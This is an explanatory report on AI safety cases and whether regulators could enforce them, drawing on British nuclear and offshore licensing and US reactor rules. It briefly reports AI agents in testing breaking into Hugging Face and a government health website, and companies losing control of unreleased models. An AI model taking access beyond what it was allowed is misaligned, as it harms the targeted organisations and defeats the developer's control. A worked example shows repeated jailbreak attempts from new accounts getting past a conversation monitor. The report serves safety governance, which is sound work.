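# Safety Cases for AI Training and Deployment, and Whether They Can Be Made Enforceable

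## What a safety case is and how one is written

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Usually the company that builds or runs the system writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator then decides whether the work may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Around 2024, researchers began working seriously on adapting it to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In 2026, developers began to write safety cases for training models as well as for releasing them.

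*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the definition of a safety case into four components. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event. The evidence includes test results, audits and expert judgement. The argument gives the reasons that evidence is relevant and sufficient. The scope, or stated context of use, specifies who can use the system, how, for how long and with which safeguards. A safety case for a chatbot with a filter therefore no longer holds once anyone can download the model and run it without the filter. The writer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until persuaded otherwise.

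A safety case resembles several more familiar documents. A test report records what happened in a test but leaves the reader to work out whether the result matters. A certificate of compliance attests that a product or its maker followed a rule, but a company can follow every rule and still sell something dangerous if the people who wrote the rules missed a hazard. An AI company's system card describes the tests and safeguards for a new model. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably already contain a safety argument, namely that the model is too weak to do serious harm. But the argument is implicit, so an outsider has to reconstruct the reasoning that leads from the test scores to the decision to release. AI companies' safety frameworks are policies for all of a company's models, whereas the writer of a safety case has to show that the company followed its policy for a particular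 model and that following it keeps the risk acceptable.

### Hazard, risk and defeater

Safety engineers distinguish between several terms that are often used interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For example, text about dangerous pathogens in a model's training data is a hazard, and a user getting a workable recipe from the model is a hazardous event. Residual risk is the risk left after all safeguards have been applied, and someone must decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radiological spill remains for as long as the plant runs.

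A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Suppose a railway claims that its trains stop within 800 metres and cites a brake test. If the engineers ran the test on dry track, the result can be accurate without showing that the trains stop within that distance in winter. A defeater can target any part of a case, including the stated context and the assumptions, according to the glossary from fortiss, a research institute in Munich.

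### The steps

A developer starts a safety case by defining its scope. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask developers to describe the whole system they want to run, including the monitoring software and the people who review flagged conversations, because a model's safety depends on these as much as on the model. This step is hard for frontier models because millions of people use them for open-ended purposes, so nobody can examine every scenario. A developer may have to narrow the permitted use until the safety argument can cover it.

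The writers then list the hazards in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what is being done about it. Clymer and colleagues translate the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific events that a reviewer can check, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Writers have some choice about which hazards to list. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues point out that a flaw such as a badly specified goal can also do harm well below that level, and ask who decides when the harm is serious enough to count.

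The next step is to set a standard of acceptability, and the published illustrations differ widely. Buhl and colleagues use a probability of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people, while Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% for a catastrophe over the whole period of deployment. If that period is a year, the second figure is ten thousand times more permissive for harm of roughly the same size. Neither group proposes its number as the right one, but the choice matters a great deal and no test can settle it. Some objectives are comparative (a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human driver), and British regulators add the duty to reduce risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For current AI models, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to use proxies, mostly thresholds of dangerous capability, because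 nobody can yet measure the risk directly.

Once a standard is in place, the developer reduces the risk. The best option is to remove the hazard altogether. If that fails, engineers make the harmful event less likely or less severe. Feakins and colleagues sketch an example in which a developer can't remove every passage containing weapons knowledge from such a large body of training text, so it trains the model to refuse. The developer finds that refusals are imperfect and adds further training in which the model reasons about the safety rules before it answers. Safeguards also have side effects. Training on human approval, for example, can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the developer may decide to accept this.

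The writers then build the argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows them to work down from the top claim, splitting it until each piece is small enough to settle with evidence, or up from existing evidence to the claim it can support. A reviewer checks whether the sub-claims, if all true, would establish the top claim, and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. For AI models, the top claim usually rests on the model being unable to do the harm, on safeguards preventing it, or on the model not trying to do it.

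Someone then has to look for defeaters, preferably someone who did not write the case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers first devised risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence examined the method and rejected it. The two groups disagree about the format, but both want people to challenge the safety case before anyone relies on it.

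A person or body must own the remaining risk, with the authority to accept it or to spend more on reducing it. Under OpenAI's proposals for its own training runs, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and each would have a veto. Acceptance is also temporary. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document, which the developer updates at fixed intervals or when something relevant changes, such as when someone discovers a new jailbreak (a way to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). In their sketch, the developer leaves a margin for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and must prepare a new case once improvements exceed that margin.

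### Two notations

A full safety case can be very long, so engineers draw diagrams to show its reasoning. The simpler of the two common notations is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which the consultancy Adelard developed. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can judge true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence goes at the bottom of the diagram, and an argument, which is the reason the evidence supports the claim, goes between the two.

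Goal Structuring Notation has more parts than Claims-Arguments-Evidence. Its claims are called goals, a strategy shows how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and a solution refers the reader to a piece of evidence. Separate boxes hold the context, the assumptions that the case leaves unsupported, and the justification for choosing a strategy. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in Britain maintains the reference text, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Its third version added a way to draw challenges, so a defeater can appear in the diagram beside the claim it challenges. "Argument" means a single link in Claims-Arguments-Evidence but the whole connected series of claims in Goal Structuring Notation.

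A diagram makes gaps easier to see if the writer draws the links. Feakins and colleagues found one published template for AI and cyberattack in which the claim of no risk rests directly on evidence, with no argument between the two. The international standard for such documents, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, specifies terms and structure but does not require a particular notation or set requirements for the quality of the content, according to iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

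### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to the public through its own website for six months. An automatic monitor reads every conversation and closes the account of anyone who seeks help with a weapon. The top claim of the safety case is that the service will give novices no material help with a biological weapon during those six months. A novice is a person without laboratory training. Before testing, the company defines help as material if novices with the model correctly plan the steps of a harmless stand-in experiment more than five percentage points more often than novices without it.

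The company splits the claim by the routes through which help could reach a novice:

- Ordinary use of the service gives no material help.
- Deliberate attempts to trick the model into helping fail.
- Nobody reaches the model except through the monitored service, and the version there is the one that the company tested.

For ordinary use, the company runs a trial with 300 novices, half with the model and the internet and half with the internet alone. The first group plans 22% of the steps correctly and the second 21%, and the upper end of the statistical uncertainty for the difference is four points. For the tricks, outside testers make 100 attempts, each from a fresh account, to get a usable answer to a question that specialists consider critical. The monitor cuts off 97 of the attempts. For access, the company has an auditor's report on the security of its servers and a log showing that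 its engineers froze the model after testing.

The case fails even though all of this evidence is sound, because accounts on the website are free. The step from "97 of 100 attempts fail" to "attempts fail" holds only if people give up when their accounts are closed. Someone who opens another account gets a new 3% chance each time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Neither of the other sub-claims covers this route, so the top claim fails too.

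Even a monitor that stops 99 attempts in 100 would leave about a 40% chance that at least one of fifty attempts gets through, so a better monitor alone would not make the argument hold. The company could check identities, so that closing an account also bars the person behind it, and then test again. It could offer the model only to vetted laboratories, which would change the stated context and require a new safety case. Or it could decide not to accept the remaining risk and not launch.

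### When a case could fall due

A company or a regulator could demand a safety case for an AI model at several points. The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large amount of data. Before pretraining begins there is no model to test, so the writer has to argue from smaller models, forecasts of ability, the choice of data and the security of the computers. A halt at this point is practical. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, though the company said it made the decision independently of any safety incident.

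Reinforcement learning runs come next, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to its scores. The model may now write and execute code, so the safety case has to cover containment during training. The developer can also test intermediate versions and stop partway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) addresses this stage and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run continues. After training, employees may use the model inside the company. This internal deployment often precedes release and can give the model access to valuable code and systems, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers it only in some cases. The last of these points is release to customers, and most of the early research on AI safety cases focused on it.

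Feakins and colleagues think that concentration is a mistake. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests before release are only one part of the case. They also oppose writing a separate case for each stage, because that would hide how an early choice of data or training method shapes later risks. A single document that grows and is reviewed at each stage would address both objections. The basis of the safety argument would still change as the model moves from training to wider access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes relying on isolation and monitoring during training, and later relying more on the model's own behavior and on system-level controls.

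The question became pressing in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A safety case due only at release would have come too late for that incident. By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

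## How nuclear and offshore regulators made safety cases binding

Nuclear operators in Britain have long worked under a rule like the one OpenAI proposed. They have to justify a reactor's safety before they build it, start it or make any major change to it, and the regulator can stop them at each point. Regulators call this permissioning, which means the activity is unlawful until they have accepted the operator's case or given consent. Offshore oil and gas companies came under a similar system in the 1990s, after a fire killed 167 people.

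### From licence to operation

Under section 1 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site without a licence, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants in Great Britain. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a summary by barristers, only a company can hold a licence and the company can't transfer it, but ONR has broad discretion over the conditions. In practice, ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence, and they apply from design to decommissioning.

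The *Licence condition handbook* (2017) from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces all 36 standard conditions of a nuclear site licence. Most require the company to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for tasks such as training or maintenance, and let the company decide what those arrangements are. ONR can then require the company to submit any part of them for approval. Once ONR has approved a part, the company cannot change it without ONR's agreement, so a procedure that the company wrote for itself can become legally binding.

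An applicant can get a licence before it has finished the safety case for the reactor. Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), it needs a competent organisation, a suitable site and arrangements for the next stage of work. It then needs a pre-construction safety report before it starts any construction that matters to nuclear safety, which usually means before it pours the first structural concrete. ONR requires the report by then because a mistake in the foundations could affect safety once the reactor is running.

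Condition 19 covers construction. The company divides the work into stages where appropriate, and ONR can require its consent before the company starts or moves from one stage to the next. A stage that the company may not pass without consent is called a hold point. Condition 21 does the same for commissioning, when engineers bring the finished plant into use and check that it performs as the designers assumed. Before normal operation begins, the company must consider the test results and a safety case that covers every change since construction started. ONR can demand to see that case and forbid operation until it consents.

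Condition 23 ties the safety case to the daily running of the plant. The company must produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and the case must identify the limits within which the operation is safe. These limits are called operating rules, and staff must keep to them at all times. For example, if the argument depends on two cooling pumps being available, the operators may not run the reactor with only one.

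Condition 14 also requires the company to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning. Condition 15 requires it to review and reassess them periodically, which British power stations generally do every ten years. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), ONR used its latest annual report to call for improvements to the periodic review at Sizewell B, and it kept another station, Hartlepool, under "significantly enhanced" attention for safety.

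ONR's strongest power is in condition 31, which lets it direct a company to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site within a period ONR sets. The company may not restart without ONR's consent. Similar powers let ONR halt construction, a modification or a reorganisation of the company's staff, and it can also withdraw a consent. Breach of a licence condition is a criminal offence, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, a text from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear sites before ONR.

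### A modification from proposal to consent

Suppose the operator of a power station wants to replace the ageing electronics that start its emergency cooling pumps. Condition 22 governs changes to existing plant, and the operator must first classify the change by its safety significance. Engineers usually judge this by how bad the consequences could be if they designed or installed the new equipment wrongly. These pumps protect the reactor core, so the change goes into the highest class.

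The company then writes the justification, which has to cover the new electronics, the period when workers are removing the old ones, and the effect on the rest of the safety case. For a change this important, the company would normally send the document to its nuclear safety committee under its own arrangements. Condition 13 requires the committee to have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operations, and no meeting can go ahead without an independent member. The company can reject the committee's advice, but if it intends to reject any of it, it must tell ONR and give its reasons.

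ONR now examines the submission, concentrating on the parts that matter most. An inspector might ask whether a single software fault could disable every pump at once. Suppose the company responds by keeping one pump on a separate, simpler circuit, and ONR sets two hold points, one before installation and one before the reactor restarts. ONR gives written consent to pass the first, and the company does the work during a planned shutdown.

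In the tests, the new system takes 14 seconds to start a pump, but the safety case was based on 10. The company has to record this result and can't restart the reactor under the earlier consent. It can either fix the delay or show by new analysis that 14 seconds is fast enough and revise the case. It also updates the operating rules, the written instructions and the maintenance schedule. The reactor may run only after ONR has consented to the second stage.

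Most changes don't go through this full process. Condition 22 requires ONR's consent only where ONR specifies it, and the company handles routine modifications under its own arrangements. Otherwise ONR would have to rule on every replacement valve. This system depends on companies classifying changes honestly, because a serious change put in a low class may never reach the hold point. ONR therefore inspects whether a company's arrangements are suitable and how its staff carry them out.

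A government taskforce reported in 2025 that nuclear safety cases had become too long and complex and that the industry was too cautious about risk, according to 39 Essex Chambers. The government accepted all the recommendations, and The Straits Times' *UK plans to overhaul nuclear regulation to speed up projects* says the deadline for implementing them is the end of 2027. ONR has begun to rewrite its guidance. In its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), an ONR deputy director says the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool for the operator. The licence, its conditions and the power to withhold consent all remain in place.

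### The numerical targets

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020) gives inspectors two numerical values for each kind of risk to help them judge whether a plant is safe enough. A risk above the basic safety level is unacceptable, and inspectors need not press for further improvement once a risk is below the basic safety objective.

For any one person on the site, the level for the risk of being killed by accidents there is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 1,000,000. A consultation draft of the next edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), applies the same two values to people off the site. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who die later from causes such as cancer, the draft sets a level of 1 in 100,000 a year and an objective of 1 in 10,000,000. That objective matches the ceiling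 in Buhl and colleagues' illustration for AI, which was for a larger disaster.

The level for large accidents goes back to a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. Its 1990 report led regulators to suggest that an accident killing one hundred to several hundred people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. This value is a judgement about what society would tolerate in return for electricity, and was not derived from a physical law or experiment.

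These numbers have no legal force. ONR states that the framework has "no legal status" and does not in itself give inspectors a basis for recommending particular actions. Some limits on radiation dose are legally binding, with regulations capping a worker's dose at 20 millisieverts a year and a member of the public's at 1. ONR also warns inspectors against arguing over small refinements to a calculation, because moving an estimate from just above a target to just below it does not make an unsafe plant safe.

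The numbers still affect how inspectors treat a plant. Under the draft, a company can keep running a plant whose risk exceeds a basic safety level only if it shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should also seek a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise they should consider shutting the plant. Even a company that meets the objective must by law make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, though ONR will probably not look for one.

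ONR now wants to make that division clearer. In its consultation, ONR (2026) proposed renaming the targets "risk indicators" and the objectives "regulatory focus levels", because inspectors use them to decide where to spend their time and they are not goals for companies. It also proposed raising several of the dose values. The one for people off the site in normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. The listed changes do not include the value for 100 or more deaths. ONR planned to publish the final text by the end of 2026 and to revisit its risk framework after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

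### Reasonable practicability and the burden of proof

The legally binding standard is a duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually speak of making risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP, and ONR treats the two phrases as interchangeable when it assesses a safety case. The meaning comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

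Mr Edwards was a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to make their roadways secure unless that was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board cited the expense of shoring up the roadways in all its mines. The court found for his widow. Lord Justice Asquith held that, before any accident happens, an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

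ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* turns the duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" into two questions for a company: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do that? The company's ability to pay doesn't change the standard it has to meet. Following established good practice is usually enough for familiar hazards, but for novel ones it is usually only a starting point, and the company has to argue from first principles.

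"Grossly disproportionate" has no fixed numerical meaning. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested that a company should spend up to about twice the value of the benefit to reduce a low risk to the public, and up to about ten times to reduce a high one. Suppose an accident would cause £2 billion of harm, including deaths and clean-up, and a new safety system would cut its annual probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 20 years. The expected benefit is 0.00009 × £2 billion × 20, or £3.6 million. If the system cost £20 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a factor of ten would raise the threshold to £36 million and the company would have to install it.

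ONR does not let such a calculation decide the matter alone, because the inputs are uncertain and a company could use them to justify poor engineering. ONR also says it has no lawful authority to weigh benefits of the plant such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on" when it decides whether to enforce the law or grant permission.

Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes this duty much easier to enforce. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove every part of the offence. But when someone is charged with failing to do something so far as was reasonably practicable, section 40 makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The prosecution first shows that the company exposed people to a risk. The company must then prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the prosecution's.

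Defendants have argued that this rule violates the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *R v Davies* in 2002, partly because a business that chooses to run a dangerous operation knows which precautions it considered and why it rejected some of them, which a prosecutor would often struggle to find out. The rule also gives a company a strong reason to keep a good safety case, since it would need a record of the options it rejected, and its reasons, to defend itself in court.

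### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

Before 1988, Britain's offshore operators had legal duties but did not have to submit a full safety case. They followed detailed rules about equipment. The Department of Energy inspected their platforms and also oversaw the development of Britain's oil and gas.

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, Occidental Petroleum's North Sea platform, removed a relief valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first one, not knowing that its valve was missing. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist fire but not a blast, and the fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline system, and then the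 gas pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 men, including two rescuers. Many of the dead had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters and were overcome by smoke.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. He found that Occidental's staff did not properly follow its work permit system and that its managers had not prepared for a major emergency. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire, but Cullen considered the inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety. He made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One was to move responsibility for offshore safety to HSE, which had no role in promoting production.

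Cullen also recommended goal-setting regulations, with some prescriptive rules where they were still useful, and a safety case for each installation. A prescriptive regulation states the method, such as how many fire pumps a platform must carry, while a goal-setting regulation states the result and leaves the company to show how it will achieve it. A platform could comply with every equipment rule without anyone having asked what would happen if a gas pipeline burst beneath the living quarters.

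The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put this into law. Companies had to submit cases for existing installations by November 1993, and from the end of November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation without an accepted case. New regulations followed in 2005. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a European directive led to further regulations in 2015, which required cases to address major environmental damage as well. The 2015 regulations cover most British waters today.

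The case has to demonstrate four things:

- The company's management system can ensure compliance with safety law, including by its contractors.
- The company has adequate arrangements for auditing that system.
- It has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident.
- It has evaluated the risks of major accidents and has taken, or will take, measures to control them as the law requires.

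The 1992 regulations also required companies to show, using quantitative risk assessment, that the crew would have a temporary refuge from fire and smoke. Companies must consult workers' safety representatives when they prepare the case.

When HSE accepts a case, it is satisfied with the company's approach to identifying and controlling its major hazards. It does not approve the design or certify that the platform is safe, and legal responsibility stays with the company. This keeps HSE from becoming a co-author of the case and stops a company from arguing after an accident that the regulator had agreed to everything. HSE still has to read the case closely enough to know whether the company has demonstrated what is required.

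Independent verification supplements HSE's review. The company lists its safety-critical elements. These are the parts whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. A competent verifier then checks whether they are suitable and in good condition. The company chooses and pays the verifier, which is a weakness, but the verifier must be independent enough of the people responsible for the equipment to judge it objectively. The company must also record any reservations the verifier has about the list or the verification scheme.

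Operating without an accepted case is an offence, and so is failing to follow its procedures, so a company cannot legally win acceptance with one set of procedures and then work by another. A company that departs from the procedures in an emergency has a defence if it proves that following them would have been worse for people's safety and that it had no time to revise the case. Conviction in the higher courts carries an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The company must thoroughly review the case at least every five years and needs fresh acceptance for any material revision.

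### The American approach

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires a licence and a long safety document, but it tells companies much more about how to build a reactor. Its regulations include general design criteria for systems such as containment and emergency cooling, and some rules set numerical limits. For most existing reactors, for example, the emergency cooling system must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if the reactor loses coolant. A British company would normally propose such a limit itself and justify it in its safety case. ONR publishes principles for judging these arguments but does not intend them as design standards.

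An American company submits a safety analysis report, and NRC staff check it against the regulations and a published review plan. Traditionally the company got a construction permit first and an operating licence later, but since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. The NRC also uses probabilistic risk assessment, mostly to supplement its rules, not to replace them. Analysts work out which combinations of failures could damage the core and estimate how often each would occur. This can reveal weaknesses that the design rules miss, such as a series of small faults.

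In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical safety goals. An average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. NRC staff later translated these into annual risks of roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. Both are stricter than Britain's basic safety level for individuals, but they average over the people near the plant, whereas British analysts look for the person most at risk. Neither American goal limits accidents with 100 or more deaths. Like ONR's targets, the goals are policy, and the NRC does not license individual plants by them.

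The two countries differ more over what happens once a plant meets the standard. A British company must keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements, and in court it has to prove that there were none left. In America, the NRC must generally show that any new demand on a licensed plant would substantially increase protection and be worth the cost. It doesn't have to show this for measures needed for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules.

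Prescriptive rules are easier to check, and a company knows in advance what will satisfy them. They work best when the regulator already understands the technology, and they can fit badly when a new design has different hazards. Goal-setting rules adapt more easily but require more judgement from the regulator. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals to turn AI safety case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases were meant for flexible, goal-setting regulation. Each country mixes the two approaches, though, and American rules are changing after President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale.

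### What makes a safety case binding

All three systems share seven parts, although the American system relies on a safety analysis report and detailed rules, while the British systems rely on a safety case.

| Part | British nuclear sites | British offshore installations | American reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | An adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety | A safety case for each installation | A safety analysis report with the licence application |
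| Gate | A licence, then consent at hold points | No operation before acceptance | A construction permit and operating licence, or a combined licence |
| Standard of acceptance | An adequate case, with risk as low as reasonably practicable | The demonstrations that the regulations list | Compliance with detailed rules, and adequate protection of the public |
| Inspection | ONR inspectors | HSE inspectors and an independent verifier | NRC inspectors based at each plant |
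| Control of changes | Classification, with consent where ONR specifies it | Fresh acceptance for material changes | Screening by the company, with a licence amendment for significant changes |
| Power to stop | A direction to shut down, with consent needed to restart | A prohibition notice | An order to suspend operation, or to suspend or revoke the licence |
| Penalties | Prosecution for breach of a condition | Unlimited fines and up to two years in prison | Civil fines, and prosecution for wilful violations |

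Before Piper Alpha, offshore operators already had legal duties, inspectors visited them, and courts could punish them. But no law required a company to set out how it would prevent a major accident and wait for a regulator's answer before it produced oil. The 1992 regulations added that requirement and set a standard for approval.

Requiring a regulator's approval loses its value if the company can freely change the plant afterwards, because the regulator accepted a safety case for the plant as it was. Nuclear regulators therefore define modifications broadly. In a British licence, the term covers new equipment, repairs, and changes to operations or to the safety case itself.

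Requiring the regulator's consent before a reactor restarts also gives the company a strong reason to produce missing evidence quickly, because it loses revenue every week the argument lasts. If the reactor could run until the regulator proved it dangerous, the company would keep earning money during the dispute. Delay can also put pressure on the regulator when a country badly needs the electricity, and a hold point then works only if the regulator is willing to keep the plant shut.

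## The view that a regulator should approve the case before training or release

Some researchers, legislators and campaigners want governments to require developers to satisfy a public authority before training, using or selling a frontier model. Nuclear regulators have a similar power, since they can keep a plant shut while its owner gathers evidence. In 2026 the idea moved from research papers into parliamentary reports and draft bills. The proposals share much of their reasoning but would give governments very different powers. Some would let a regulator hold a model back until the developer has made its case, while one would let the government act only after persuading a judge that a disaster is imminent.

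### Why the developer should have to prove it

Buhl and colleagues made an early, cautious case for using safety cases in AI regulation. They recommended that governments encourage companies to write them and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Wasil and colleagues, including Clymer, went further in *Affirmative safety* in 2024. They proposed that regulators set limits on risk and that a company show, before it develops or deploys a high-risk system, that it will stay below those limits. "Affirmative" means that the company needs positive evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of danger. Buhl later joined the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, where in 2025 she and colleagues sketched the argument a company might make before using an AI research agent internally.

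People who hold this view point out that the developer knows the most about the model. It has the training records, the intermediate versions and the reports of what went wrong, while outsiders see what it chooses to share. In Britain, AISI relies on voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that this does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A government that had to prove an unreleased model dangerous would have to get most of its evidence from the company it was trying to stop.

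By itself, this argument supports only a duty to hand over evidence. A government could demand full disclosure and still bear the burden of proving that a model is dangerous. The burden of proof matters when all the evidence is in and nobody can tell whether the model is safe. Ordinary law then lets the company go ahead, while permissioning makes it wait. Waiting is the better default only if wrongly approving a model does much more harm than wrongly refusing one.

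Supporters think a regulator should approve the case first because later penalties can't undo some harms. The threat of a fine or lawsuit can deter a company, but a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether the disaster costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. The Society for Computers and Law, a British group for technology lawyers, reports that MPs heard that nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied and distributed them widely. A regulator that finds a fault after such a release has no central service to switch off.

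Harm can also come before release, as it did when agents OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* noted that British laws that could cover AI apply mainly at deployment. British regulators can't test a system before deployment or prevent its release. A rule that covered only release would also let a company keep its most dangerous model in-house and use it to build the next one. The campaigners' letter therefore asks for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

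The last argument is that a duty to make a case can still work when the technology changes. If a law requires a particular test, companies may have to keep running it after it no longer suits newer models. Under a goal-setting rule, the developer has to find a test that works. Buhl and colleagues value this flexibility because it also draws on developers' expertise and resources, but they warn that regulators would need the staff and procedures to review the results. The law must also define who has to comply, and that definition can become outdated quickly. Anthropic (2026), for example, proposes covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, but it expects that dangerous models may eventually need fewer.

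### What governments and legislators proposed

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published on 18 November, found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. They include weak controls on training and containment, no requirement to prove safety before release, and no power to halt deployment. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether it has met it.

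The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary of the recommendations, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company can't control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. With technical advice from AISI, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the regulator would enforce their decision.

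These powers could work in two ways, and the summary of the recommendations is consistent with both. The bill could make training unlawful without consent, so that a company has to wait even when the regulator is slow or short of staff. Or it could only let the regulator intervene, so that the company can go ahead until the regulator acts. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed four safeguards, which do not include prior approval. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, they are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit.

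California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from a panel of four experts on the same day. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that companies would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The state could order a shutdown itself if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The published summaries do not include a general requirement for the state's consent before each new stage.

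Australia's government had announced plans for legislation on 10 November, the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
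- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The announcement did not include draft legislation, a start date or a definition of a frontier AI company. It also did not mention approval before training or release, so under the current outline a company could train or release a model without approval and face penalties later for any breach.

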